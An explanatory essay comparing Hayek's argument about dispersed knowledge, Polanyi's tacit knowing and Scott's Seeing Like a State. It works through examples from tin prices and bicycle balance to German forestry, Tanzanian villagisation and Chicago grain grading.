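# Hayek's knowledge problem, Polanyi's tacit knowledge and Scott's Seeing Like a State

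## Hayek on dispersed knowledge and Polanyi on tacit knowledge

The knowledge problem is an argument about the limits of central authority. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) held that the knowledge a society needs to allocate its resources is scattered among its members, and that no single person or office has all of it. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, held that people know much that they cannot put into words. James C. Scott (1936–2024), an American political scientist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify the places they rule in order to administer them, and in doing so destroy practical know-how that was never in their records. Readers often conflate these three related arguments, though each concerns a different obstacle to central authority.

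Hayek and Polanyi both wrote during a dispute over socialist planning. In a 1920 essay, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not calculate rationally. Once the state owned all the mines and machines, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices, and officials could not tell an economical method of production from a wasteful one. Hayek published the essay in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a collection he edited. The socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could announce prices, tell managers to treat them as given, and then raise the prices of goods in shortage and lower the prices of goods in surplus. Abba Lerner defended a similar scheme. Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the question, and promised him a statue in the hall of the future board. By the 1940s, many on both sides agreed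 that an economy needs prices of some kind, but they disagreed about whether a board could find good ones.

### Hayek: facts that nobody holds together

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) opens by conceding that if somebody knew everything relevant about what people want, what resources exist and what each resource can do, finding the best allocation would be a matter of pure logic. Economists have already worked out the condition that allocation must meet, which is that any two goods must trade off against each other at the same marginal rate in all their uses. If a tonne of steel can replace two tonnes of timber in shipyards but three in house-building, moving a little steel from the shipyards to the builders frees timber without reducing the output of either.

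The data exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people, so Hayek rejects the supposition that any one person has them all. On his account, every economy involves planning, and the dispute is about who should do it. He thinks the more efficient arrangement is likely to be whichever one puts more of the existing knowledge to use.

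Some of that knowledge is scientific, in the sense of general rules. Hayek concedes that a panel of well-chosen experts may command the best of it, though somebody still has to choose the experts. But people also know the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty journeys of tramp steamers, an estate agent's knowledge is almost entirely of temporary opportunities, and an arbitrageur profits from local differences in the price of a commodity. Hayek thinks each is as useful to society as someone who knows a better technique, though none of them has discovered a law of nature. Such local knowledge can be used only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively helps to make it.

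Hayek objects that a central planner would have to collect dispersed knowledge as statistics, which group unlike items under one heading and ignore differences of place and quality. Suppose a ministry records 40,000 tonnes of coal. The figure is usable because it omits that some of the coal is wet and some lies at a pit with a flooded railway siding, but those details determine what the coal is good for this week. Officials who rely on totals also underestimate how much there is to decide, because totals change slowly and the economy seems to run itself between large investments. Hayek thinks the totals hold steady because people keep making corrections, such as when one supplier steps in as soon as another fails to deliver.

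Leaving decisions to the person on the spot solves only half the problem, since that person knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek uses the example of tin to show how prices provide the missing information. Suppose a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears. The few buyers who know about it bid up the price. A canner who knows of neither event sees that tin costs more, and uses less of it or switches to a substitute. The price of the substitute then rises, so its users economise too, and the effect spreads to other substitutes in the same way. Tens of thousands of people adjust, though perhaps only a handful of them know the original cause.

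Hayek stresses that the canner does not need to know which of the two events made tin scarce. That is truer of this month's purchases than of a decision to rebuild a factory around aluminium, which depends a good deal on whether the mine is on strike or exhausted. Hayek claims only that people adjust in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly, and he admits that prices guide them less well as they become more rigid.

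Lange's scheme also has prices, so the tin example does not refute it. Hayek's objections to it were mostly about speed and detail. *Against Polanyi-Centrism* (Bladel 2005) quotes him asking in 1940 whether a centrally planned system could even distantly approach one in which the people immediately concerned make the changes at once, and arguing in 1935 that planners would have to deliberately disregard small differences to keep their calculations manageable. Both are claims about degree, and a faster planning board with finer categories would weaken them. Nothing in the 1945 essay implies that the shipper's knowledge is inexpressible. The shipper could tell a ministry which steamer sails half empty, but there are too many such facts, they go out of date quickly, and the shipper may not know which are worth reporting until a customer turns up.

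### Polanyi: knowledge that its owner cannot report

Polanyi was interested in people who could not report what they know, even if a ministry asked them to. He held a chair of physical chemistry at Manchester until 1948, then moved to one in social science. Smith (2003), in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, quotes his best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's everyday example is recognising faces. A person can pick out an acquaintance among thousands, yet their description of the face might fit many strangers. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, notes that the British police kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice Gold and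 recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking about.

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explains such cases by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone looking at a face has *focal* awareness of the face and *subsidiary* awareness of its features, which they rely on to recognise the face without focusing on them. Polanyi also calls the features the *proximal* (near) term and the face the *distal* (far) term, and says that we attend from the proximal to the distal. For example, a beginner using a blind man's stick feels jerks against the palm, while a practised user feels the pavement at the far end. Polanyi preferred to speak of tacit *knowing* rather than tacit knowledge because joining clues into a whole is something a person does.

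In a stereoscope, each eye sees a flat photograph taken from a slightly different position, and the viewer sees one solid scene. The photographs are proximal and the scene is distal, and no explicit instruction can make anyone see it. The process also cannot be reversed. Festré (2019) explains in *Michael Polanyi's Vision of Economics* that we cannot identify all the clues we have joined, and that we lose their joint meaning when we return to the clues themselves. Polanyi suggests saying the word "table" twenty times while attending to the movement of the lips and tongue, which makes the word lose its meaning. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt in the same way.

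Polanyi thinks analysis can still help people learn a skill. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts involved and help in training, provided the learner then puts them back together. Subsidiary awareness also need not be unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body, but still could not say by what principles he keeps his balance.

The best-known example is the bicycle, and it comes with a formula. On level ground, a rider who leans at an angle θ from the vertical while travelling at speed v stays up by following a curve of radius

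r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Gravity tends to tip the leaning rider further over, in proportion to g sin θ. The turn tends to throw the rider back upright, in proportion to (v²/r) cos θ. Setting the two equal gives the formula. For small angles tan θ is nearly the angle itself, which yields the version Polanyi prints: the radius must vary as the square of the speed divided by the imbalance. At a lean of 5° and a speed of 5 m/s (a relaxed 18 km/h) the radius comes to about 29 metres. At 10 m/s it comes to about 117 metres, because doubling the speed quadruples the curve.

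Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and those who do make no use of it on the road. The example shows that a person can have the skill without knowing the rule, and vice versa. It does not show that the principle of balancing a bicycle is beyond words, since physicists can state it. Polanyi describes such knowledge, when written down, as "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

Polanyi then makes a much larger claim, that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, and that wholly explicit knowledge is "unthinkable". He argues from a regress. Someone who has memorized a driving manual must still match its words and pictures to actual pedals, and if another manual explains the matching, he must apply that one too. Definitions end in somebody pointing at an example, and the learner has to see for himself what is being pointed out. Medical students struggle for weeks with X-rays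 of the lung before they can see the shapes their teachers see. Polanyi thinks science also depends on tacit knowledge, since no rule determines which problem is worth starting on, or whether a contrary result refutes a theory or comes from a fault in the apparatus.

Polanyi also cites a laboratory experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but could not say which syllables they were. C. W. Eriksen questioned the result in 1956 but confirmed it in 1960. Even so, Polanyi says he would not rely on it so heavily without his other evidence. The regress argument is stronger, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. It shows that a written rule needs a competent reader, but it does not show how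 much competence a given rule needs, which may be very little, or that a machine could never acquire the same ability in some way other than being told.

### One directorate and 100,000 firms

Polanyi also had an argument against planning that does not depend on tacit knowledge. *Michael Polanyi's Critique of Economic Planning* (Bíró, 2021) traces how Polanyi's criticism moved from the public emotions behind planning to the claim that nobody could administer it. Polanyi published the mature version in 1948 as "The Span of Central Direction".

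In a manuscript from the same year, *The Government of Dynamic Systems*, Polanyi (1948) imagines a committee of zoologists told to stock the earth with as many rabbits as it can support. They set out to measure the soil, climate and predators of every hillside, and never finish. If they instead released a few pairs in each region, the rabbits would spread until births balanced deaths everywhere. Polanyi thought that prospectors, scientists and factory managers distribute themselves in broadly the same way, each watching what the others have done.

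Polanyi quantifies the difference in the 1948 article, in a passage that Bladel reproduces. He says that an economy of n productive units needs n times more adjustments per unit of time than a central authority can make. If 100,000 businesses were put under one directorate, he argues, the rate of adjustment would fall to about 1/100,000 of its usual value, and production would fall to the same extent. He adds that the exact figure is unimportant, because any reduction of that order amounts to a standstill.

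Simple counting reproduces the ratio. Suppose each of 100,000 firms needs one adjustment a day, and each adjustment involves one other firm. Managers who deal with one another directly work in parallel and make all 100,000 adjustments. An office that decides at the pace of a single manager makes one. The ratio is 1/n only if the office takes cases one at a time, makes no general rulings that settle many at once, and lets no subordinate settle any. Output must also fall in proportion to adjustments. This is the weakest assumption, because a factory that receives no new orders can carry on with yesterday's, and in a quiet year it might do so for a long time before the mismatch became serious.

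The obvious reply is to delegate. Give every official ten subordinates, and 100,000 firms need five tiers and 11,111 officials. Let each official settle one case a day, and send each case to the lowest official who is over both firms. The result depends on who deals with whom:

| Arrangement | Cases settled per day, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| One office, no delegation | 1 |
| Five tiers, each firm's partners scattered evenly over the economy | about 210 |
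| Five tiers, with only one case in ten passing up from each tier to the next | about 11,100 |
| Firms deal with one another directly | 100,000 |

When firms' trading partners are scattered, nine cases in ten involve firms in different top-level divisions, so they all go to the one official at the top while most of the junior officials sit idle. When partners are well clustered, all the officials are busy, and together they handle one case in nine. Polanyi's fraction therefore no longer holds once work is delegated, but a bottleneck remains. Its severity depends on how much of the trade between firms crosses divisions of the organisation chart. Hiring more officials, or faster ones, eases it further.

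Polanyi could answer that real delegation abandons the system he was attacking. His manuscript defines a corporate body as one in which subordinates take detailed directions from a superior at frequent intervals, and a ministry that lets its plant managers bargain with each other no longer fits that definition. But the Soviet Union had a planning ministry and produced a great deal of steel. Bladel reports that Polanyi responded by refusing to call the Soviet economy "socialist", on the ground that no existing economy could fit the label. Defended this way, the theorem is about a definition, because no actual planned economy can count against it. In practice, it supports only the weaker claim that working hierarchies leave a lot of adjustment to the people at the bottom.

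Polanyi believed that he was tougher on planning than Hayek and Mises, because they warned that it led to servitude and so seemed to grant that it was feasible. Hayek rejected this contrast in a letter of 15 November 1948, telling Polanyi that planning as the planners imagined it was "just impossible", that he had said so many times, and that Polanyi's argument "beautifully supplements mine".

### Where the two part company

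Hayek and Polanyi are both associated with *spontaneous order*, the order that arises as people adjust to one another without following a plan. Scholars usually credit Hayek with the phrase, but Jacobs shows in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* that Polanyi wrote of "spontaneously arising order" in 1941, in a journal that Hayek edited, and of "spontaneous order" in 1948. Hayek first used the phrase in 1960, on two pages of *The Constitution of Liberty*, one of which reproduces a passage from Polanyi. Bladel replies that Hayek was writing about "spontaneous institutions" as early as 1933, and that John Stuart Mill and the economist Wilhelm Röpke both used the exact phrase "spontaneous order" before Polanyi. Hayek therefore published the idea before Polanyi, though he used the phrase later.

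Oğuz (2010), in *Hayek on tacit knowledge*, traces Hayek's move from writing about skills and "techniques of thought" in the 1930s to "tacit knowledge" in the 1960s, and finds that he used Polanyi's concept in many writings but did not follow through on its implications. According to Festré, Hayek saw tacit knowledge as part of the abstract way in which any mind classifies what it perceives, while Polanyi saw it as personal and bodily, held by someone committed to finding something out.

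It is anachronistic to read Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge into Hayek's 1945 essay. Hayek's examples are mostly facts that the people who knew them could state, such as idle machines or surplus stock, and he is content to leave scientific knowledge to experts. Polanyi would not have left it to a planning board of experts. In the 1930s and 1940s he opposed a British movement, led in part by the physicist J. D. Bernal, that wanted the state to direct research towards social needs. He liked to recall a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked to name a technical use for the theory of relativity and neither could. Festré quotes him as saying that the atomic bomb provided one within months. In such a case a planner of science lacks knowledge that nobody has yet, so pooling what the experts know would not supply it.

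They also disagreed about what an unplanned order is for. Hayek's market has no purpose of its own, and people in it follow general rules of conduct while pursuing whatever ends they like. Polanyi's favourite orders, science and the common law, each serve an ideal. In *The Logic of Liberty*, Polanyi (1951) contrasts scientists with women shelling peas, whose total output is only the sum of what each has shelled. Scientists build on one another's results, and judges on one another's decisions. Both work under the authority of professional opinion. Jacobs points out how strong that authority is in science, where leading scientists control appointments, publication and money, and can speed up or slow down a whole line of research. He reasonably wonders how spontaneous such an order is, and notes that Hayek classed science among organisations because it pursues a single goal. Polanyi thus thought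 that an order without a central planner still involved authority, and the freedom he cared about most was the freedom to serve truth or justice by one's own judgement.

Polanyi and Hayek disagreed even more on economic policy. Polanyi admired John Maynard Keynes and complained in 1949 that Hayek had turned "an indifferent eye" on mass unemployment. His *Full Employment and Free Trade* (1945), which Festré summarises, argues that when people save more than businesses invest, money stops circulating and employment falls. The government, he argued, should fill the gap by paying for part of its ordinary spending with newly issued money. He added a condition, the principle of neutrality, that the state must not start new enterprises or change its other policies merely to put the money into circulation, so that markets go on deciding what people produce. He also wanted public health care and schooling,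 and thought that abolishing inheritance was the best way to reduce inequality.

This does not contradict Hayek's case against planning. A treasury can judge from a few national totals whether too little money is circulating, without knowing which steamer is half empty. His objection came from his theory of the business cycle, in which new money enters through particular channels, distorts prices on the way, and draws investment into projects that later fail. If he was right, even a government that changes only the total amount of money distorts the prices that the canner and the shipper rely on.

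## Scott on legibility, high modernism and metis

Hayek and Polanyi wrote about knowledge that never reaches the centre, while Scott was more interested in what a government does with the little that does reach it. He came to the subject through studying peasant life, and the Schumacher Center for a New Economics notes that he was careful to deny any affinity with Mises and Hayek.

### Making a place legible

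Scott's Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) describes a small road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Four other nearby towns have a "Durham Road" too. This works well for residents, who can tell from the name where the road goes. It would not work for an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls the road Route 77. Scott says the number adds *legibility*, meaning that a stranger can now read the landscape and act on it.

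States wanted legibility mainly to raise taxes and armies. In 1427 Florence tried to record the name, age, wealth and land of everyone under its rule, at a time when few Tuscans had surnames. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames were less common where the state had less presence. The survey failed largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and stalled.

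Such records also change what they describe. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street to estimate a house's size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott thinks their health suffered for over a century. In a later reply to critics at Cato Unbound, he describes officials creating a social group. The Dutch in Batavia, on Java, classed some residents as "Chinese", though these people did not describe themselves that way and their customs blended into those around them. The Dutch gave them a separate zone, courts, schools and headmen, and after about sixty years the group thought of itself as Chinese.

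### The German forest

Scott's model case is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there practised *cameral science*, the management of a prince's revenues, and wanted one number for each forest, the income it could yield every year. Foresters therefore counted timber and firewood. They left out the foliage that villagers used for fodder and thatch, the bark villagers used for tanning and medicine, and nearly all the other plants and animals.

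To count the timber, they marked off a sample plot and sorted its trees into five size classes, each with a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*. *Seeing Like a State* describes assistants carrying boxes of nails in five colours and hammering the matching nail into every tree. The number of nails missing from each box gave the number of trees in that class. Foresters estimated the volume of a standard tree by treating its trunk as a cone:

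V = πr²h / 3,

where r is the radius at the base and h the height. A trunk 40 centimetres across and 30 metres high comes to about 1.26 cubic metres, so 200 of them hold about 250. The foresters added up the five classes and scaled the total from the plot to the forest. Tables of growth rates then told them how much they could fell each year without running down the stock.

After simplifying the description of the forest, the foresters simplified the forest itself, clearing the old mixture and planting Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age, in straight rows. Work crews could follow a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs. For nearly a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost, and foresters elsewhere copied them.

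On Scott's account, growth then declined. Trees of one species and age were more vulnerable to storms, disease and pests. Clearing away underbrush and dead wood had also driven out many of the insects, birds and mammals that help build soil. The first planting had drawn on fertility built up by the old forest, leaving much less for the second. Spruce takes roughly 80 to 100 years to reach felling size, so no forester could see two generations of trees in one career, and the first harvest made the method look sound. Foresters later spent heavily on fertiliser and pesticides, and tried to bring back some of the missing animals.

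### Four conditions for disaster

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott argues that not every simplification ends badly, and that the worst disasters of state planning combined four conditions. The first is the administrative ordering of nature and society, which gives officials the means to intervene. The second is *high modernism*, a strong confidence that people can redesign society from above through scientific and technical reason. The third is an authoritarian state willing to use force to carry out the design. The fourth is a civil society too weak to resist it.

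Between 1973 and 1976, Tanzania moved about five million people, roughly a third of its population, into planned villages. Most rural Tanzanians had lived in scattered homesteads, which made them hard to tax and to supply with schools or clinics. President Julius Nyerere and his officials also believed that modern farming meant large fields, machinery and expert direction, and many of them regarded peasants' own methods as backward. Nyerere had first asked people to move, but few did, and in late 1973 he made it compulsory. Officials and militia burned or unroofed some of the houses of people who did not move. In 1969, mainland Tanzania's only legal party had already shut down the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of villages that had organised their own communal farming.

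Planners often lined up the new houses along main roads, where officials could reach them. Many farmers now lived too far from their fields to guard crops easily against animals, or had to farm unfamiliar soil. Their knowledge of which crop did well on which slope was of little use in the new place. Food production fell and the government had to import large amounts of grain. Drought struck and oil prices rose in the same years, so villagisation accounts for only part of the shortage, and it is hard to say how much. Scott points out that the campaign did far less damage than Soviet collectivisation. Tanzania's government was less ruthless and had fewer means of coercion, and many peasants found ways to evade it.

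Brasília fits the conditions less well, because an elected president, Juscelino Kubitschek, built it in a democracy. Lúcio Costa and Oscar Niemeyer designed Brazil's new capital in the late 1950s with separate zones for work, housing and traffic, and with few of the street corners where Brazilians were used to meeting. Scott reports that by 1980 three-quarters of its population lived in settlements the planners had not anticipated. The absence of the third condition, an authoritarian state, may help explain why the city turned out dull and unequal but no worse than that.

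### Metis, and why formal order needs it

Scott uses *metis*, the Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus, to mean practical skill that people acquire by doing a particular thing in a particular place. A ship's captain who has crossed an ocean hands over to a local pilot at the harbour mouth, because the pilot knows that port's currents and sandbanks. In the Malay village where Scott did fieldwork, red ants were ruining the fruit of a mango tree. An old man, Mat Isa, knew that a species of black ant would fight them. He laid out dried palm fronds for the black ants to lay eggs in, waited for the eggs to hatch, and propped the fronds against the tree, where the black ants drove off the red ones.

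Metis overlaps with Polanyi's tacit knowing, but some of it is easy to put into words. Scott's favourite example is the advice Squanto is said to have given settlers in New England, to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. The rule is useful because the leaves' growth depends on how warm that spring has been, while a date in an almanac is the same every year. It might fail in a region with different oaks. This kind of metis is local but not tacit, so a ministry could write it down if its officials asked farmers.

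Scott calls formal order "parasitic on informal processes", meaning that a formal scheme depends on practices that it neither recognises nor can create alone. Workers exploit this dependence in a work-to-rule strike, and Scott mentions Paris taxi drivers who brought traffic to a halt by obeying every article of the highway code. Brasília likewise depended on builders and servants, though its plan provided no homes for them. In Scott's forest example, the informal processes were the soil-building work of fungi and insects rather than human skill. His analogy between the forest and society is loose here, because peasants, unlike insects, can refuse an order or quietly break it to keep a bad scheme going.

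Scott did not want to preserve every old skill. He remarks that nobody with matches needs to make fire with flint, and that people who can afford a washing machine gladly give up scrubbing clothes on a stone in the river. He also told his critics at Cato Unbound that he was "not a defender of local knowledge and practice across the board", since local practice can be oppressive. Revolutionary France, for example, replaced the medieval estates with citizens who had equal rights. Scott calls this a great emancipation, but adds that it made possible the mass conscription of Napoleon's wars.

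Scott concludes that legibility is a capacity, neither good nor bad. Officials need to identify people both to pay them disability benefits and to watch political enemies. *Seeing Like a State* includes a map that the city of Amsterdam made in 1941, under German occupation, to show where Jews lived, and Scott observes that the same information could have been used to feed them. The purpose matters, as he says, but a register usually outlasts the government that compiled it. Much of the information behind the Amsterdam map came from population records that Dutch officials had kept before the war for ordinary reasons. People deciding whether to build a register therefore have to consider its later users as well as its present ones.

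### Does the forestry story hold up?

The forest example appears in the book's first chapter and in most summaries of the book, so errors in it matter. Scott's evidence for the decline comes mainly from the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 per cent. On that estimate, a hectare that once grew 10 cubic metres of wood a year would still grow 7 or 8. That is a serious loss for its owner, but "catastrophic", Scott's word in the 2010 essay, is too strong.

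The comparison with an old-growth forest is also doubtful. By the eighteenth century, villagers had grazed animals and cut wood in many German forests for generations. They had also raked up the leaf litter for animal bedding, which strips nutrients from the soil. In such places local practice had exhausted the land before anyone planted spruce, and plantations may have raised output well above its earlier level. However, the historian Joachim Radkau has argued that princes exaggerated the shortage of wood to justify tighter control of the forests. That would support Scott's account of their motives, but not his account of the soil.

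Later measurements do not show a general collapse either. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (2014), Hans Pretzsch and colleagues used plots that foresters had measured for over a century. They found that spruce stands were growing about 10 per cent faster than in 1960, and thought that warmer weather and nitrogen from the air were the likely reasons. Extra nitrogen could hide damage to the soil, so this does not refute Plochmann, but it makes a steep long-run decline hard to believe.

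Scott made a plainer mistake about *Waldsterben*, or "forest death". He says the term arose to describe the decline of the planted forests, but it became widely known in the early 1980s in a debate about air pollution. The soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich had warned that acid rain was killing German forests, and *Der Spiegel* put the subject on its cover in 1981. Pure spruce stands were among the worst affected, partly because spruce needles also acidify the soil. But the alarm was about power stations and exhaust fumes, and it is not evidence that a century of monoculture had depleted the soil.

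Scott's claim that uniform stands are fragile has held up better. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) excerpts Gabriel Popkin's *Science* report on a huge dieback that he says climate change triggered. In 2002, Friederike and Jörg von Beyme bought nearly 500 hectares of forest, with tall, neat rows of Norway spruce that they planned to sell. Popkin found a hillside there bare of trees and covered in brambles, though it had been green and shady four years earlier. Drought weakens spruce, and bark beetles then spread easily from one tree to the next. A mixed forest would probably have lost fewer trees, but the same dry years killed beeches too.

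Scott concedes in a footnote to the 2010 essay that his short account of forestry is also simplified. The case still illustrates how a record of something can become a plan for remaking it, but it is much weaker evidence that such plans end in ruin.

### The choice of cases

In a 1999 review of the book for the London Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright accused Scott of being carried away by a good story. Seabright begins with a couple who bought a vineyard in the Languedoc in the early 1970s, with no experience of making wine. They followed the advice of two professors, an oenologist and a geologist, and critics were soon comparing their wine with the great wines of Bordeaux. Seabright says that nobody he tells this story to expects the vineyard to succeed, because people enjoy hearing that book learning has failed, although they forget this preference when their children fall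 ill or they board an aeroplane.

The vineyard is weaker evidence for theory than Seabright needs. The oenologist, Émile Peynaud, had worked in the Bordeaux wine trade since his teens and had advised many of its châteaux, so the couple were hiring a good deal of metis as well as scientific knowledge. But the bias Seabright describes is real, and *Seeing Like a State* presents one failure after another.

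Seabright also complains that Scott runs two arguments together. He finds one compelling, that certain schemes failed because their designers were fixated on visual simplicity. He is much less interested in the general story of theories that fail in practice. The distinction helps sort Scott's cases. Brasília looks magnificent from the air, and Tanzanian officials seem to have taken houses in a neat line as a sign of progress in itself. The straight rows of the German forest, by contrast, made felling cheaper, so whatever went wrong there, the foresters had not simply mistaken neatness for efficiency.

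Seeing Like a State is about failures, so it can show how they happened but not how often standardisation fails. In public health, standardisation has often succeeded. The Soviet Union made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1919 and had eliminated the disease at home by the mid-1930s. The vaccination campaign met all four of Scott's conditions, so they cannot be sufficient for disaster. It probably succeeded because a vaccine, unlike a crop, works in much the same way in every district. Scott makes a similar point when he writes that metis matters most where conditions are changeable and particular. If so, his list needs a fifth condition, that the outcome depends heavily on local circumstances the planners have ignored.

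In Scott's defence, his subtitle refers only to "certain schemes" that have failed, and he does discuss successes. He credits the American Centers for Disease Control, which collects standard reports from hospitals, with the early detection of AIDS and Legionnaires' disease. Understanding Society's *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) interprets him as fundamentally anti-authoritarian, not anti-scientific or anti-modern. That interpretation fits his four conditions, because two of them concern power and none concerns science as such.

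The worldwide campaign against smallpox also relied on more improvisation than its reputation suggests. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for the mass vaccination the plan required. He radioed missionaries and asked them to send runners to every village in their areas and report any cases, then vaccinated mainly around the outbreaks. The outbreaks stopped, and the campaign later adopted the method in other countries. Foege needed a standard vaccine and a map of cases, as well as people who knew the villages and superiors who let him depart from the plan.

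## Where Scott and Hayek disagree about markets

Hayek would have agreed with much of *Seeing Like a State*, including its respect for the person on the spot. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist Brad DeLong (1999) accused Scott of restating the Austrian case against planning without acknowledging its source. He counted only six references to Hayek in Scott's index and none to Mises, and he suspected Scott of fearing that his debt to the Austrians would turn him into a "Thatcher-worshiping libertarian". DeLong made this criticism as a self-described liberal Keynesian and social democrat who thinks Hayek was wrong about a good deal else.

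Scott had already rejected an alliance with Hayek in the introduction to *Seeing Like a State*. He says there that his conclusions apply to "market-driven standardization" as much as to bureaucracy, and that large-scale capitalism simplifies as drastically as any state, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he has called himself a "crude Marxist". He did little to develop his point about capitalism, and DeLong called it "at best undemonstrated". The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007), also wished that Scott had spelled out his reasons, but thought they were present in the book and partly compelling. Robert Reamer's *Markets and Metis* (2024) tries to work out what those reasons were.

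### Facts, skills and what competition does to them

Reamer points out that Hayek and Scott mean different kinds of local knowledge. Hayek's shipper knows a fact, that a certain steamer will sail half empty this week, while Scott's harbour pilot has a skill, guiding ships through a harbour. Prices plainly help the shipper, because a rise in freight rates makes the empty space worth finding, but it is less clear how they would help the pilot.

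The distinction between Hayek's local knowledge and metis is less clear than Reamer suggests. In a later lecture, Hayek extended the relevant knowledge to include a capacity for finding out particular circumstances, which Reamer still regards as distinct from metis. But this capacity can look a lot like metis. An estate agent who has worked in one town for years may have learned to sense which owners are about to sell, and probably could not explain how. The more useful difference may be how long the knowledge takes to build up. A tip about a steamer is worthless by the next month, but people may need generations to work out how to farm a particular hillside, and their descendants can lose the method if they stop using it for a few decades.

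Reamer concludes that Hayek cared about using knowledge more than preserving it. Hayek admitted that competition exerts "a kind of impersonal compulsion" on people to change how they live, and that some of them might find progress a curse. Yet he thought people should follow inherited moral rules even when nobody can say what they are for, because the rules may embody more trial and error than any one person could go through. Reamer asks, in effect, why the same reasoning does not apply to inherited ways of farming or building. He borrows the essayist Nassim Taleb's point that old practices often include redundancy, which looks wasteful but works as insurance.

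Suppose a tenant farmer sows four varieties of wheat and earns 5 per cent less in a normal year than a neighbour who sows only the highest-yielding one. About once in thirty years a blight comes that would ruin the neighbour. Until then the neighbour can afford a higher rent, so he may outbid the cautious farmer for the land before the blight arrives. A Hayekian could answer that a lender who foresaw the blight would charge the neighbour more. But that requires somebody to know about the risk. On Hayek's own account of inherited rules, the farmer sows four varieties because his father did, and quite possibly nobody knows about the risk.

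DeLong doubts that practical skill, which Scott calls metis, is disappearing. He finds it everywhere in modern business, from the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode past a supermarket scanner to a pilot's feel for a 747 after hours in a simulator. He also notes that earlier large firms created the modern skills whose loss Scott mourns. This is a good answer to the claim that capitalism destroys metis in general, but it doesn't address the loss of local knowledge, such as which slopes on a hillside flood, because skill with a scanner can't replace it.

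### What a price leaves out

Hayek compared the price system to dials an engineer watches, and praised it for passing on only the most essential information. Reamer observes that this makes a price a form of legibility. Prices remove the need for everyone to survey the whole economy, but they do so by reducing each good to a number.

Long-distance trade usually needs another simplification, because buyers who cannot inspect the goods need standard categories. Scott gives the example of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago, taken from the historian William Cronon, in an interview quoted in Farrell's *Scott versus Hayek* (2010). According to Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), wheat once travelled in sacks, and each farmer's wheat stayed separate until a final buyer had looked at it. The railways then brought steam-powered elevators, tall warehouses that lifted loose grain into bins. Keeping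 each owner's grain apart left bins half empty. In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, sorted wheat into three categories: white winter, red winter and spring. A farmer who delivered spring wheat now got a receipt for the same quantity of spring wheat, though not for his own. Once outsiders trusted the Board's grades, a New York dealer could order 5,000 bushels by telegraph without seeing a sample.

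By 1860 spring wheat was No. 1 if it weighed more than 59 pounds a bushel, No. 2 if it weighed 56 to 59, and Rejected if it weighed less. An ounce either side of 56 pounds could change the price by ten cents a bushel, or $50 on a family's crop of 500 bushels. It also gave the elevators an opportunity. Suppose an operator took 1,000 bushels of No. 2 at 59 pounds and 1,000 of Rejected at 55. Mixed together they averaged

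(59 + 55) / 2 = 57 pounds,

so all 2,000 bushels were now No. 2. If Rejected wheat sold for ten cents less, the operator had made $100 by emptying two bins into one. The exact weights had dropped out of the grade and therefore out of the price, but the man with the scales still knew them.

Grades could also distort grain prices. In June 1868, speculators bought up so much No. 2 spring wheat that it sold for more than the better No. 1. Traders who had promised to deliver No. 2 could not fulfill their contracts with anything else, so some bought No. 1 and had it graded down.

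However, prices had left out even more information before the Board introduced grades. Cronon cites an 1852 report of four farmers who brought wheat to Chicago. One farmer's wheat was sprouted, another's was dirty, a third's was deliberately mixed with chaff, and the fourth's was clean. All four got between 47 and 50 cents a bushel. Grading gave farmers a reason to clean their wheat. Chicago is therefore an awkward example for Farrell, who argues on Scott's behalf that prices and standards systematically destroy tacit knowledge. A commenter on Farrell's post offered the obvious Hayekian reply, that traders will subdivide a category once enough of them care about the differences. Chicago's traders did that, going from three categories of wheat in 1856 to ten grades in 1860.

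Scott also says in the interview that grading reduced the whole region to monocropping. But the Board graded corn, oats, rye and barley too, so the grades alone gave nobody a reason to plant only one crop. They did remove any reward for qualities the inspectors ignored, such as how the flour tasted.

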